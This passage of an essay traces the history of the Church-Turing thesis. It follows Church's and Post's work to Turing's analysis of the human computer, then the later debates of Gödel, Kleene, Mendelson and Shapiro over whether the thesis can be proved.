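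At the end of the lectures Gödel defined the general recursive functions, so the footnote looks like an early statement of Church's thesis. He denied this in a 1965 letter to the logician Martin Davis, saying he had conjectured only that every finite computation is a recursion of some kind. In 1934 he was "not at all convinced" that his general definition covered every possible kind of recursion.

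### Church's first proposal

According to Wilfried Sieg's *Step by Recursive Step* (1997), Church formulated his thesis in terms of lambda-definability in February or March 1934. He proposed it to Gödel, who regarded it "as thoroughly unsatisfactory", as Church recalled in a November 1935 letter to Kleene quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

Church replied that if Gödel proposed any definition of effective calculability that seemed even partially satisfactory, Church would prove that lambda-definability included it. Gödel's only idea at the time was to leave "effectively calculable" undefined, write down axioms for its generally accepted properties, and see what followed.

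Gödel's reaction is understandable. The lambda calculus was part of a system that Church had designed as a foundation for logic, and Kleene explains that its notation removes an ambiguity in expressions like *x*⁴ + 3*x*² + 2, which can stand for a number or for a function. This origin gives no reason to expect the calculus to capture everything a clerk can calculate. Kleene had shown that many functions are lambda-definable, but that doesn't show that every calculable function is.

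The axioms would not have been easy to find either. An obvious candidate is that if *f* and *g* are effectively calculable, so is the function that takes *x* to *f*(*g*(*x*)). But the class of all functions also satisfies this axiom, and every other axiom that only describes how to get new calculable functions from old ones. To prove that a problem has no decision procedure, one also needs an axiom that excludes some functions. Logicians worked out axioms of this kind only decades later.

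Gödel soon gave a rival definition, general recursiveness, in his lectures. According to the same letter, he asked how it related to effective calculability, but did not think one could satisfactorily identify the two "except heuristically". He accepted the identification only after Turing's paper.

Church stated his thesis in terms of Gödel's recursive functions when he announced it publicly in April 1935. *Step by Recursive Step* is also titled "Why Church needed Gödel's recursiveness for his Thesis", though Sieg calls his answers tentative. The 1936 paper suggests one reason. A recursive function gets its values from derivations of equations by fixed rules, so its definition is already a small formal system. It is then natural to ask whether a larger system would evaluate more functions.

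### The definition of 1936

Church called effective calculability a "somewhat vague intuitive notion" and proposed to define an effectively calculable function of positive integers as a recursive function or, equivalently, a lambda-definable one. He thought this definition was justified "so far as positive justification can ever be obtained" for choosing a formal definition to match an intuitive notion.

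Church justified the definition partly by the fact that two very different definitions, lambda-definability and recursiveness, turned out to be equivalent, though he considered them equally natural. In outline, the proof that every lambda-definable function is recursive starts by letting *F* be a formula that defines the function and *n* an argument.

1. Apply *F* to the formula for *n*.
2. List all the formulas obtainable from the result by the substitution rules of the lambda calculus.
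3. Find the first formula on the list to which no simplifying substitution applies. This is the formula for the value, so read off the number.

Church and J. Barkley Rosser had proved that a formula can have only one such final form, apart from the choice of variables, so the list cannot produce two different values. Once one codes formulas as numbers, every operation in these three steps is recursive. The search in step 3 is also recursive, by another theorem in Church's paper: if, for every *x*, a recursive test succeeds for at least one number *y*, then the function that gives the least such *y* is recursive.

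The two definitions are equivalent, but both could still leave out some effectively calculable functions. Church therefore considered two informal explanations of effective calculability, one by algorithms and the other by proofs, and argued that both yield only recursive functions.

### Calculation by an algorithm

On the first explanation, a function is effectively calculable if there is an algorithm for calculating its values. Church described an algorithm much as Shoenfield later did, as a method that produces a finite sequence of expressions for each argument *n*. The method must be effective at each step, in testing whether the sequence is complete, and in calculating the value at the end.

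For example, let *F*(*n*) be the largest odd number that divides *n*. The clerk writes down *n*, keeps halving the last number until it is odd, and gives that odd number as the value. For 12 the sequence is 12, 6, 3, so *F*(12) is 3.

Church's argument replaces the algorithm with two functions. The first, *G*, takes the argument and the sequence so far, and gives the next expression or a signal to stop:

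| Argument | Sequence so far | *G* |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | nothing | 12 |
| 12 | 12 | 6 |
| 12 | 12, 6 | 3 |
| 12 | 12, 6, 3 | stop |

The second function, *H*, agrees with *G* except that it gives the value *F*(*n*), here 3, where *G* gives the signal to stop.

Church turned these into functions of numbers by using his coding by powers of primes, first on the symbols in each expression and then on the expressions in a sequence. The empty sequence has the code 1. The signal to stop is 10, which is not the code of any expression because 10 = 2 × 5 skips the prime 3.

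Suppose now that *G* and *H* are recursive. Church said only that the rest follows by a "straightforward argument", which one can fill in like this:

1. Start with *x*₀ = 1, the code of the empty sequence.
2. Get *x*ₖ₊₁ by multiplying *x*ₖ by the next prime raised to the power *G*(*n*, *x*ₖ). This adds one expression to the sequence. Since *G* is recursive, so is the function that gives *x*ₖ for every *n* and *k*.
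3. Find the least *k* for which *G*(*n*, *x*ₖ) = 10. There is one, because the algorithm always stops, and the theorem about searches shows that finding it is recursive.
4. *F*(*n*) is *H*(*n*, *x*ₖ), so *F* is recursive.

Only the supposition that *G* and *H* are recursive is open to doubt. Church reached it by two assumptions. He first took the informal requirements on the algorithm to mean that *G* and *H* are effectively calculable. In a footnote, he remarked that without this or a similar interpretation, it is hard to see how "algorithm" could have any exact meaning. The first assumption is fairly harmless because it only restates the requirements in terms of code numbers. He then took "effectively calculable", as applied to *G* and *H*, to mean "recursive". The conclusion depends on this second assumption, but the footnote does not defend it.

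### Calculation by proof

On the second explanation, a function *F* is effectively calculable if some suitable system of logic proves each of its values. The system must have a name for every positive integer and an expression *f* for the function, and it must prove the equation "*f*(*m*) = *n*" exactly when *F*(*m*) = *n*.

The word "exactly" excludes inconsistent systems. An inconsistent system of the usual kind proves every equation, so it would prove that a function's value at 5 is 1, and also that it is 2, 3 and so on. Church had reason to be careful about this, since Kleene and Rosser had recently proved that his own system of logic was inconsistent, and only the lambda calculus part of it survived.

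The axioms and rules must also be restricted. Otherwise every function would count as effectively calculable, because we could make every true equation about it an axiom. Church required that each rule be an effectively calculable operation, that there be an effective way to list the rules and the axioms if there are infinitely many, and that there be an effective way to determine which expression stands for which number.

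He allowed infinitely many rules because he wanted each rule to have only one result. The rule "From *A*, infer *A* or *B*" has a different result for each formula *B*, but one can replace it with a list of rules, one for each *B*, that a clerk can write out by rote.

Church then wrote "Suppose that we interpret this to mean" and restated all the requirements with "recursive" in place of "effective". Under this interpretation, the rules are recursive operations, and recursive functions list the rules and the axioms. A recursive function therefore lists all the theorems. To find *F*(*m*), one goes through this list until an equation of the form "*f*(*m*) = *n*" appears, so *F* is recursive.

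Gödel had stated similar conditions in his lectures, as Church acknowledged, but in terms of primitive recursion. Gödel also noticed in 1936 that moving to a stronger system adds no calculable functions, though it does add theorems. For example, a system that deals with sets of numbers, and sets of such sets, proves more theorems than one that deals only with numbers. But if the stronger system proves all the values of a function, so does a much weaker one, because searching through the stronger system's proofs is a calculation that the weaker system can represent.

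### Why the steps should be recursive

In *Step by Recursive Step* and elsewhere, Sieg objects that Church did not explain why the individual steps of a calculation must be recursive. Someone who doubts that every effectively calculable function is recursive has the same reason to doubt that *G*, *H* and the rules of a logic are recursive.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that a new method for calculating a function *F* has the clerk write the value as the first expression. Then *G* gives *F*(*n*) at the first step, so assuming that *G* is recursive amounts to assuming that *F* is, and the argument gives no independent reason to believe either.

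Breaking a calculation into steps is more useful when the steps are simpler than the function. To calculate Ackermann's function, a clerk only replaces one side of an equation with the other. When the equations are coded as numbers, this operation is primitive recursive, although the function isn't. Primitive recursion therefore fails a test that general recursion passes, which is whether repeating steps of one kind until a result appears always gives a function of the same kind.

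Church proved that calculating a non-recursive function would require at least one kind of step that is not recursive. Nobody had an example of such a step, but Church could not rule one out because he had no argument based on what a clerk can do in one step.

### Post's worker

Emil Post started from the individual steps of a calculation. In *Finite Combinatory Processes* (1936), he described a worker in an endless row of boxes who can only mark a box, erase a mark, move to an adjacent box, and check whether a box is marked. Post knew Church's paper but wrote independently of Turing.

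The directions are finite in number and stay the same for every question in the class. Each has one of three forms:

- Mark the box, erase its mark, or move one box to the right or left. Then follow a specified direction.
- Determine whether the box is marked. Follow one specified direction if it is and another if it isn't.
- Stop.

Post represented a positive integer *n* by marks in the first *n* boxes to the right of the starting point. Here are directions for finding out whether *n* is even, where one mark at the end means "yes" and an empty row means "no":

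1. Move right, then follow direction 2.
2. If the box is marked, follow direction 3. If not, follow direction 7.
3. Erase the mark, then follow direction 4.
4. Move right, then follow direction 5.
5. If the box is marked, follow direction 6. If not, follow direction 8.
6. Erase the mark, then follow direction 1.
7. Mark the box, then follow direction 8.
8. Stop.

If *n* is 2, the worker erases both marks, comes to an empty box at direction 2, marks it and stops. If *n* is 3, the worker comes to the empty box at direction 5 and stops with nothing marked. The worker doesn't have to count the erased marks or remember anything about them. The only record of whether their number is odd or even is which direction comes next.

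In Post's terminology, a set of directions solves a general problem if a worker following it never has to mark a marked box or erase an empty one, always reaches the direction to stop, and always ends with the right answer. Termination and correctness are explicit conditions, as in the modern definition of an effective method. Post also noticed that if somebody else supplies the input by marking boxes here and there in an endless row, the worker can never be sure of having found the last mark. Numbering the problems and representing each number by an unbroken row of marks avoids this.

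Post expected his formulation to be equivalent to recursiveness, but he also wanted it to have "psychological fidelity", meaning that it should match how people actually solve problems of this kind. He planned to describe wider and wider kinds of procedure and show that each reduces to the simple one. For instance, a worker who uses two different marks can do nothing more than a worker who uses one, because two ordinary boxes can represent a single box that is empty, has the first mark or has the second.

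### Definition or hypothesis

Post's "working hypothesis" was that all such wider formulations reduce to his own, and he thought Church's identification of effective calculability with recursiveness was also a working hypothesis. If the programme succeeded, he thought, the hypothesis would become a natural law. He added in a footnote that the work of Church and others had already taken the identification well beyond a working hypothesis. But he objected to presenting it as a definition, because this hides a discovery about the limits of human mathematical powers and "blinds us to the need of its continual verification".

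In *A Note on the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936), Church wrote that he had earlier "proposed a definition of the commonly used term" *effectively calculable* and used it to prove his unsolvability result. Because he was defining a term already in use, rather than a new one he could define however he liked, his definition could misrepresent what people meant by it.

In a 1937 review of Post's paper, Church objected that effectiveness in the ordinary sense has no exact definition, so a hypothesis about it has no exact meaning. He thought that computability by an arbitrary machine, subject to restrictions of finiteness, adequately represents the ordinary notion, and that if effectiveness is defined this way, "the need for a working hypothesis disappears".

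This reply isn't convincing, because an identification can fail even when one side of it is informal. Suppose that someone in the 1920s had defined the effectively calculable functions as the primitive recursive ones. Ackermann's function would have shown that the definition was wrong, because anybody can see, without an exact definition of "effectively calculable", that a clerk could calculate it from its equations. Checking for such failures is what Post meant by verification. Church also looked for evidence that his definition was adequate, which would make no sense if he had been free to choose any definition he liked.

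The results also lose much of their interest if the identification is only a convention, because the negative answer to the Entscheidungsproblem depends on that identification. Post made the same point about Gödel's theorem and Church's results. He thought they could support conclusions about all symbolic logics and all methods of solution only if the identification were a natural law.

Jack Copeland writes in the Stanford Encyclopedia that Post criticized Church "quite properly". He adds that Church's definition combines the thesis with its easy converse. Post's warning mainly concerns the thesis itself. Kleene named it "Church's thesis" in 1952, and logicians have mostly used the word "thesis" since.

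### Hilbert and Bernays on evaluation by rules

Paul Bernays corresponded with Church from December 1934 to August 1937, as Sieg describes. In 1939 Hilbert and Bernays published an improved version of the idea of calculation by proof in the second volume of *Grundlagen der Mathematik*. They called a function *regelrecht auswertbar* (roughly, "evaluable according to rules") if some suitable formal system proves the correct equation for each of its values.

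Hilbert and Bernays placed stricter conditions on the formal system than Church did. The most important is that the relation "the derivation with code number *d* is a derivation of the formula with code number *e*" must be primitive recursive. A clerk can then check any derivation within a number of steps that can be calculated in advance by primitive recursion.

The functions that one can evaluate in such systems are exactly the general recursive functions. It is easy to mistake them for the primitive recursive functions, because the condition on derivations refers to primitive recursion and German writers at the time often called primitive recursive functions simply "recursive". Ackermann's function, for example, is evaluable according to rules but is not primitive recursive. Its three equations, together with rules for substituting numerals and replacing equals with equals, form a system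 that meets the condition and in which one can derive every value of the function.

The proof in the other direction uses a search. To find *F*(*m*), the clerk tries *d* = 0, 1, 2 and so on until *d* is the code of a derivation of an equation "*f*(*m*) = *n*", and then reads off *n*. Each check is primitive recursive, but there may be no primitive recursive limit on how many checks the clerk needs. Because of this search, the class includes functions that are not primitive recursive.

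Hilbert and Bernays's argument appears much less circular than Church's. Church assumed that the steps of a calculation are recursive and concluded that the function is recursive. Hilbert and Bernays assumed only that checking a derivation is primitive recursive, and primitive recursive functions are a much narrower class whose calculations obviously end. Someone who doubts that general recursion covers every calculable function might still accept this assumption.

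However, Hilbert and Bernays still assumed this about the steps rather than deriving it from an account of what a person can do, so their argument does not exclude a clerk who can tell at a glance whether any given Diophantine equation has a solution. Excluding such a clerk requires examining how much a person can take in and change in a single step of a calculation on paper, as Turing had done three years earlier.

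## Turing's analysis of the human computer

Church asked which functions have an effective method. In *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, Turing (1936) asked instead what processes a person can use to compute a number. He warned that any answer must ultimately appeal to intuition, which made it "rather unsatisfactory mathematically". In his main argument, in section 9, he considered a person calculating on paper and asked how much they can take in and change in a single step.

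### The conditions

Turing supposed that the clerk writes symbols in squares, as in a child's arithmetic book. He then replaced the page with a tape, a single row of squares, because he thought readers would agree that no calculation needs two dimensions.

Szabó notes that Turing gave no argument for replacing the sheet with a tape. Robin Gandy later remarked that it is not entirely obvious that a calculation can be moved from a sheet to a tape and stay local, with each step still involving only nearby squares. In column addition, for example, the clerk looks from one digit to the digit below it. If the tape lists the sheet's rows one after another and each row has 200 squares, those two digits are 200 squares apart on the tape.

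The clerk can still get from one to the other by small steps. They tick the first square of the upper row and the first square of the lower row, then the second square of each, and so on until they reach the digit they started from. For the last digit in a row, this takes roughly 80,000 moves, compared with one on a sheet. Gandy was right that a single local step on the sheet may not be one on the tape, but the clerk gets the same result.

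Turing allowed only finitely many kinds of symbol. If there were infinitely many, he argued, some would differ too little for the clerk to tell them apart. Suppose each symbol is a dot somewhere on a line 10 mm long, and the clerk can distinguish positions only if they are at least 0.1 mm apart. Then at most 101 positions can serve as different symbols. In a footnote, Turing extended the argument to symbols of any shape, measuring the difference between two symbols by how much ink must be moved, and how far, to turn one into the other. The restriction limits the clerk very little, because a string of existing symbols can be used instead of a new one, as the digits 1 and 7 are in 17.

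There is also a limit *B* on the number of squares the clerk can observe at one moment. We can read 17 at a glance, but we can't tell at a glance whether a row of 9s has fifteen or sixteen digits. To observe more than *B* squares, the clerk has to look more than once.

When the clerk's attention shifts, each new square must lie within a fixed distance *L* of a square they have just observed. Turing considered the objection that people can also recognize some distant things immediately, such as a theorem with a particular number. They can do this in a paper of ordinary length, but a reader looking for Theorem 157767733443477 would have to compare numbers figure by figure, perhaps ticking the figures off in pencil, so finding the theorem would take many steps. Turing was willing to make an exception for squares each marked with its own special symbol, because there can be only finitely many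 of them.

The clerk's next step may depend on what Turing called the clerk's "state of mind" as well as on the symbols in view. Someone adding a column of figures, for instance, may have to remember to carry a 1. Turing supposed that only finitely many such states matter to the calculation because, as with symbols, if there were infinitely many, some would be so similar that the clerk would confuse them. A clerk who needs to remember more can write it down.

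Finally, Turing split the work into operations so elementary that "it is not easy to imagine them further divided". In each operation, the clerk either changes the symbol on one observed square or shifts their attention from one square to another, and may also enter a new state of mind. The clerk's current state of mind and the observed symbols determine the next operation and the state that follows it.

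Each of these conditions makes part of the informal idea exact:

| Turing's condition | Informal criterion |
|---|---|
| A tape of squares, with finitely many kinds of symbol | The work needs only pencil and paper |
| At most *B* squares in view at once | A human being can do the work, without insight into the whole problem |
| Shifts of attention of at most *L* squares | A human being can do the work, without insight into where to look |
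| Finitely many states of mind | The instructions are finite in number |
| One changed symbol at a time | Each step is simple enough to do by rote |
| State and observed symbols determine the next operation | The instructions are exact |
| None | The work ends after finitely many steps |

The clerk needs only finitely many instructions because there are only finitely many possible situations. With *m* states of mind and *k* kinds of symbol, including the blank, there are at most *m* × *kᴮ* combinations of a state and the symbols on *B* observed squares, read in a given order, and one instruction for each combination is enough.

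Turing's limits on symbols and observed squares also rule out a clerk who can tell at a glance whether any given Diophantine equation has a solution. If there are 20 kinds of symbol and the clerk can see 10 squares, there are 20¹⁰ possible views, or about ten trillion. The clerk might respond correctly to every equation short enough to fit in one view, but a finite table could do the same. The clerk has to read a longer equation in parts. Turing's conditions do not mention ingenuity, but they severely restrict its use, because a single step can depend only on a limited amount of information.

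### Machines that never finish

The conditions don't require the clerk to finish. Turing's subject was real numbers, many of which have endless expansions, so he designed his machines to print figures forever. His first example prints 0 and 1 alternately. He called a machine *circular* if it prints only finitely many figures, either because it stops or because it keeps moving without printing any more, and *circle-free* otherwise. Only circle-free machines compute numbers, so a machine that stops does not compute one.

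Turing obtained functions from these endless sequences by taking the value for *n* to be the number of 1s between the *n*th 0 and the next 0. Another of his machines prints 001011011101111 and so on. There are no 1s between the first 0 and the second, one between the second and the third, and two between the third and the fourth, so this sequence gives the function *n* − 1. Its value for 5 can be read off only after the machine prints the sixth 0.

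If 0 appears infinitely often, each value arrives after finitely many steps. Termination is therefore still required, but as a condition on everything the machine will ever print, which nobody can check by examining single steps. Turing proved that no machine can determine, for every machine, whether it is circle-free. Most textbooks now use machines that stop when they have the answer, like the one in the next example.

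### Adding one to a binary numeral

In binary notation 1011 stands for 8 + 2 + 1, or 11. A clerk can add 1 to any binary numeral as follows:

1. Go to the last digit.
2. If the digit is 0, change it to 1 and stop.
3. If the digit is 1, change it to 0 and look at the square to its left.
4. If that square is blank, write 1 in it and stop. Otherwise go back to step 2.

Starting from 1011, the clerk writes 1010, then 1000, then 1100, which is 12.

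These instructions are clear enough for a person, but "Go to the last digit" is not a single operation. A clerk who sees one square at a time has to move along the numeral until a blank appears, and then go back one square. In the table below, the clerk starts on the first digit in the state "find end":

| State | Symbol | Write | Move | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| find end | 0 | 0 | right | find end |
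| find end | 1 | 1 | right | find end |
| find end | blank | blank | left | carry |
| carry | 1 | 0 | left | carry |
| carry | 0 | 1 | none | stop |
| carry | blank | 1 | none | stop |

For 1011, the clerk takes five steps to find the last digit and three to add 1. (A line that both changes a symbol and moves combines two of Turing's simple operations.) The last line of the table is for numerals such as 111, where every digit turns into 0 and the clerk writes a new 1 in front.

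The same six lines work for numerals of any length. The clerk does not have to remember how many 1s they have changed, only that there is still a 1 to add, which "carry" records. A person can see 1011 at a glance and write 1100 straight away. A table for a clerk with a wider view could include a line for this, but the clerk would still need something like "carry" for numerals too long to see at once.

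### From the clerk to an ordinary machine

Turing then described a machine that does the clerk's work. It has one internal state for each of the clerk's states of mind, and it scans the *B* squares that the clerk observes. The clerk's state of mind and the observed symbols determine what the clerk does, so a finite table can specify the same action for the machine at each step. This stage of the argument needs no new assumption about people.

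An ordinary Turing machine scans only one square. Turing stated, without giving the details, that for every machine of the wider kind there is an ordinary one that computes the same sequence. One way to build it is this:

1. Use *B* different marks to show which squares the wider machine is scanning.
2. Go along the tape from the first mark to the last, remembering the symbol at each. There are at most *kᴮ* combinations to remember, so finitely many internal states are enough.
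3. Choose the wider machine's next operation from the state and these symbols.
4. Go back and carry it out, by changing one symbol or moving one mark.

The marks may be far apart. For example, a clerk can check whether a long word reads the same backwards by keeping one finger at each end, comparing the two letters and moving both fingers inwards. The ordinary machine has to run from one end to the other for every comparison. It may need thousands of steps to do what the wider machine does in one, but the number is always finite.

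Szabó, following Wilfried Sieg, groups Turing's conditions under two headings. *Boundedness* limits what the clerk can recognize at once, and *locality* limits which squares they can change and how far they can shift their attention. It is a theorem that a Turing machine can compute every number that a clerk satisfying both conditions can compute. The informal part of the argument is the claim that anyone calculating by fixed rules satisfies them.

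### The note of instructions

According to Szabó, many scholars, including Post, Gödel and Kreisel, have considered the states of mind the weakest part of the analysis. It is unclear how to count states of mind or tell one from another.

Turing gave another version of the argument that avoids states of mind. A clerk can always stop work, forget it and come back later, as long as they leave a note explaining how to go on. Turing imagined a clerk who does this after every step. Each note has to contain instructions for carrying out one step and writing the next note.

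In the binary example, one note is enough for the whole of the carrying: "If the ticked digit is 1, change it to 0, move the tick one square to the left and leave this note again. If the ticked digit is 0, or the ticked square is blank, write 1, remove the tick and leave the note 'Finished'." The work on 1011 then looks like this:

| Tape | Note |
|---|---|
| 1011′ | carry |
| 101′0 | carry |
| 10′00 | carry |
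| 1100 | finished |

Turing's "state formula" consists of the symbols on the tape followed by the note. It contains everything the clerk, or anyone taking over, needs to continue. Turing assumed that a single axiom in first-order logic can express how each state formula determines the next. If so, a machine can write down the state formulas in sequence, using the same kind of search through proofs that he used in a separate argument from logic.

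The notes replace something private with something that anyone can read. Turing also set no limit on how many different notes there may be, so this version does not depend on a finite number of states. But a note could be a million words long, and nothing in this version guarantees that its instructions are simple. This version relies instead on the assumption about the axiom, which resembles Church's assumption that each step of a calculation is recursive. Someone who doubted Church's assumption could doubt this one as well. The limits on what the clerk can see and change give a reason to accept it, so the notes are best read as a replacement for states of mind within the main argument. Turing himself said that one could regard this version as a modification of that argument.

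### Why Church and Gödel preferred it

In his 1937 review of Turing's paper, Church said it was "evident immediately" that Turing's definition matches the ordinary idea of effectiveness, and he counted this as an advantage over the other definitions. In 1941 he said it had "a more immediate intuitive appeal" than his own. Turing called his account only "possibly more convincing", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

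The difference is the size of the steps. In a calculation with recursive functions, one step may replace a term in an equation with an equal term, and these terms can be of any length. To check that a term of 500 symbols matches the left side of an earlier equation, a clerk has to compare the two symbol by symbol, like the reader looking for Theorem 157767733443477. Sieg (2006), in *On mind & Turing's machines*, explains that Turing moved from steps that make sense in arithmetic to the underlying handling of symbols. One can argue from a person's limits that these smaller steps must be bounded and local. The steps in the equations do not meet those limits, so Church had no comparable argument for them.

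Gödel had rejected Church's first proposal, but in a lecture draft from the late 1930s he wrote that Turing had established the correct definition of mechanical computability "beyond any doubt". His reasons there concerned a machine with finitely many parts, rather than the clerk. One puts in a slip of paper with some numbers on it and turns a crank, and after finitely many turns the machine stops with the value of the function on the paper. He credited Turing with showing that such machines compute exactly the general recursive functions.

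Sieg points out that Gödel's early praise of Turing's work appeals to an equivalence between two exact definitions. Taken literally, it gives no reason to think that either definition covers every mechanical procedure, so it takes Church's thesis for granted. The praise is therefore weak evidence that section 9 had convinced Gödel. By 1964 he was describing Turing's work as an analysis of the concept of a mechanical procedure, and thought it finally allowed a "precise and unquestionably adequate" definition of a formal system. He also told the logician Hao Wang that nobody who understood the question and knew Turing's definition could choose a different concept.

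### Gödel's objection

Despite this praise, Gödel spent much of his career looking for gaps in Turing's argument, according to *Turing's philosophical error?* (Hodges 1998). In a 1972 note, he claimed to have found one. He read Turing as arguing that mental procedures cannot go beyond mechanical ones, and objected that the mind "is not static, but constantly developing". He argued that we understand abstract terms more precisely as we use them, and come to understand new ones. The number of distinguishable states of mind may be finite at each stage, he said, but may grow without limit as the procedure goes on.

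Gödel's example was the search for stronger axioms of infinity, which state that ever larger infinite sets exist. Mathematicians find such axioms by thinking about what "set" means. He admitted that nobody understood this process well enough to turn it into a definite procedure, and that doing so would take a substantial advance in our understanding of the basic concepts of mathematics.

Sieg replies that Turing never argued for the claim that Gödel attributed to him. Turing was describing routine calculation, and a person carrying out a mechanical procedure should not develop new concepts while doing it. If a clerk gains a deeper understanding of number halfway through a long multiplication and changes the method accordingly, the clerk is no longer following the instructions.

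Kleene was harsher, calling Gödel's idea "pie in the sky" (quoted in Chen 2022, *Intuition and Ingenuity*). For Kleene, an algorithm has to be a fixed set of instructions that one person can communicate completely to another before the work begins. Chen thinks that this misses Gödel's point, because Gödel accepted Turing's definition of a mechanical procedure. He was suggesting that there may also be finite procedures that are not mechanical, rather than proposing a new kind of algorithm.

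This seems right, and it removes most of the conflict. Gödel's procedure would depend on insight into the meaning of abstract terms, which the definition of an effective method excludes. If someone made it work, it would show that people can do more than follow effective methods, but it would not be an effective method that Turing had overlooked. Cassou-Noguès (2008), in *Gödel and Turing's thesis*, adds another reason why the two men seem to disagree. On a literal reading, Turing set out to define what is calculable by "finite means", but Gödel read him as defining "mechanical" procedures. This left Gödel free to criticize the idea that all finite procedures are mechanical.

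A growing number of states would not be enough to take a clerk beyond Turing machines. Wang observed that the growth would also have to be non-computable. Suppose that a clerk has a new, longer table of instructions each day, and that a fixed rule produces each table from the one before. A single machine can keep the current table on its tape, as Turing's universal machine does, look up each step in it, and apply the rule at the end of the day. The clerk could therefore go beyond Turing machines only if no rote rule governed the changes, as with the community of mathematicians that discovers a new axiom every year.

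Some commentators have tried to reconcile Gödel's two attitudes by suggesting that he rejected the argument from states of mind and accepted the one from written notes. Chen finds this artificial, because Gödel never singled out one argument and Turing presented them as closely connected. The suggestion would not help Gödel much either. The argument from notes allows any number of different notes, but it still depends on a single axiom that governs every step, and there is no such axiom if the clerk's understanding develops in a way that no fixed rule describes.

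### Senses or instructions

Turing wrote that the justification for his definitions "lies in the fact that the human memory is necessarily limited". According to Chen, the philosopher Oron Shagrir thinks Gödel regarded this appeal to human limits as superfluous. On this reading, mechanical procedures are finite because of their role in defining formal systems, and no facts about people are needed to explain why.

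The exact limits of human senses do not affect which functions can be calculated, or the answer to the Entscheidungsproblem, because the argument works for any finite *B* and any finite number of symbols. A being who could see a million squares at once and distinguish a million symbols would need fewer steps than we do, but it could calculate only the same functions.

The idea of a method supplies some of the limits by itself, but not all of them. Instructions that one person can give another must be finite, so they cannot contain a separate rule for each of infinitely many symbols or states. But a finite instruction can still require a step that nobody can do by rote, such as telling at a glance whether any given equation has a solution. If we simply stipulated that the steps of a formal system are mechanical, we would leave "mechanical" unexplained, as Church did with his steps.

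Turing fills this gap by appealing to what people can take in at a glance. He needs to assume only that a person working by rote responds to a limited amount of information at each step. Gödel could have accepted this and still held that the mind as a whole has no such limit. In 1946 Gödel himself suggested that an absolute definition of what people can define in mathematics might need an element from "the psychology of the being who deals with mathematics". Sieg remarks that Turing's definition of computability had made very fruitful use of such an element.

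## Whether the informal notion is sharp enough for proof

If Turing described human computers correctly, a Turing machine can calculate whatever they can. Stephen Kleene did not think anyone could turn this into a proof of the Church-Turing thesis. He wrote in 1952 that the original idea of effective calculability is "a somewhat vague intuitive one", so the thesis needs evidence instead. Salmon collects similar statements by Kalmár, Rogers and others, and this was the standard view for a long time.

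A vague term can still appear in a proof. "Tall" is vague, but it follows from its meaning that a man over seven feet is tall. Logicians also give proofs about effective calculability, and Kleene's argument would rule these out too. Textbooks state as a theorem that some effectively calculable functions are not primitive recursive, and Salmon's theorem about tests for effectiveness uses only the informal idea.

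### The half that is already proved

Elliott Mendelson once agreed with Kleene but changed his mind in *Second Thoughts about Church's Thesis and Mathematical Proofs* (1990). He pointed out that logicians already had a proof of the converse, that every recursive function is effectively calculable. For total functions it goes like this:

1. A clerk can write 0, add 1 to a number, or copy out one of several numbers.
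2. If a clerk can calculate two functions, they can substitute one into the other by calculating the inner value first.
3. If a function is defined by primitive recursion from functions a clerk can calculate, the clerk can start from its value at 0 and work upwards.
4. If a clerk can carry out some test on pairs of numbers, and for every *x* some *y* passes, they can find the least such *y* by trying 0, 1, 2 and so on.
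5. Every total recursive function can be built from the functions in step 1 by the operations in steps 2 to 4. So a clerk can calculate all of them.

Mendelson called this "as clear a proof as I have seen in mathematics". Péter would have wanted a constructive proof that the search in step 4 ends, but on the classical reading of "there is", the proof is hard to doubt.

Mendelson thought that the harder half might be provable too. He denied that "recursive function" is the more precise term, because mathematicians define functions in terms of sets, and the idea of a set is no clearer than that of a function. Smith (2007), in *Church's Thesis after 70 Years*, accepts this but argues more simply that the thesis is that two descriptions apply to the same functions. A loose description can apply to exactly the same things as a precise one, as when "those guys over there" picks out exactly Kurt,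 Stephen and Alonzo.

Janet Folina prefers to reserve the word "proof" for deductions in an axiomatic system. By that standard, neither half of the identification has a proof, and neither does the theorem about primitive recursive functions. Smith is willing to give up the word. He cares whether an argument for the harder half could be as convincing as the argument for that theorem.

### Rhubarb and coal

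In 1954 Turing discussed a claim closely related to his thesis, that every systematic method corresponds to a certain kind of puzzle. He thought that one should support this claim with propaganda rather than try to prove it, because its status is "something between a theorem and a definition".

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes handwritten material in which Turing compared the phrase "systematic method" to the word "vegetable". We understand both well enough for ordinary purposes, but "vegetable" becomes hard to apply in a game of twenty questions. Turing asked whether rhubarb is a vegetable or a fruit, whether coal is vegetable or mineral, and whether the lettuce he ate at lunch had become animal yet. He thought our ordinary understanding of "systematic method" is also inadequate when we ask whether any such method answers a certain class of questions, because we then have to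 say of every method anyone might propose whether it is allowed.

This explains better than Kleene did why one half of the identification is so much easier. A carrot is enough to show that some vegetables are orange, but to show that no vegetable is pink, we have to decide whether rhubarb is a vegetable. The five steps above mention only methods that everybody accepts, but the thesis is about all methods, including any doubtful ones.

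Gödel thought that the concept of a mechanical procedure has no doubtful cases, and that cases seem doubtful only when we perceive the concept unclearly. He told Hao Wang that the concept had been sharp all along, but that nobody had seen it clearly until Turing's work. He had some reason to believe in such a concept, having observed in 1946 that computability, unlike provability and definability, does not depend on the choice of formal system.

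That shows that the recursive functions are a natural class, but not that anyone had this class in mind before 1936. In 1934 Gödel did not know whether his own definition covered every kind of recursion. His uncertainty could mean that he hadn't yet seen the sharp concept clearly, or that there was no definite concept to see.

### Open texture

Shapiro (2006), in *Computability, Proof, and Open-Texture*, takes the second view. The term "open texture" comes from the philosopher Friedrich Waismann, who in 1945 imagined a creature that looks like a cat but later grows to a gigantic size. *Open Texture and Analyticity* explains Waismann's point that nothing has yet determined whether the word "cat" applies in this new case. Speakers have to decide whether the creature is a cat with extraordinary properties or a new species, and either decision may be consistent with everything they meant before.

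"Computable" was open in this way. Someone who knew only ordinary sums could not have said whether Ackermann's function is computable, because *A*(4, 2) takes too long for anyone to work out. "Can be computed" might have meant "can be computed in a lifetime". Logicians decided to ignore the number of steps but to require that each step need little intelligence. Hermann decided differently about limits stated in advance, and Péter about constructive existence.

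Smith agrees with this much but thinks that Shapiro moves too quickly from one stage of the process to the next. He separates three levels:

- a loose idea of what can be computed, based on familiar examples
- the informal but idealised notion of effective calculability, with small steps, a limited clerk, and no limit on time or paper
- exact notions such as "recursive" and "computable by a Turing machine"

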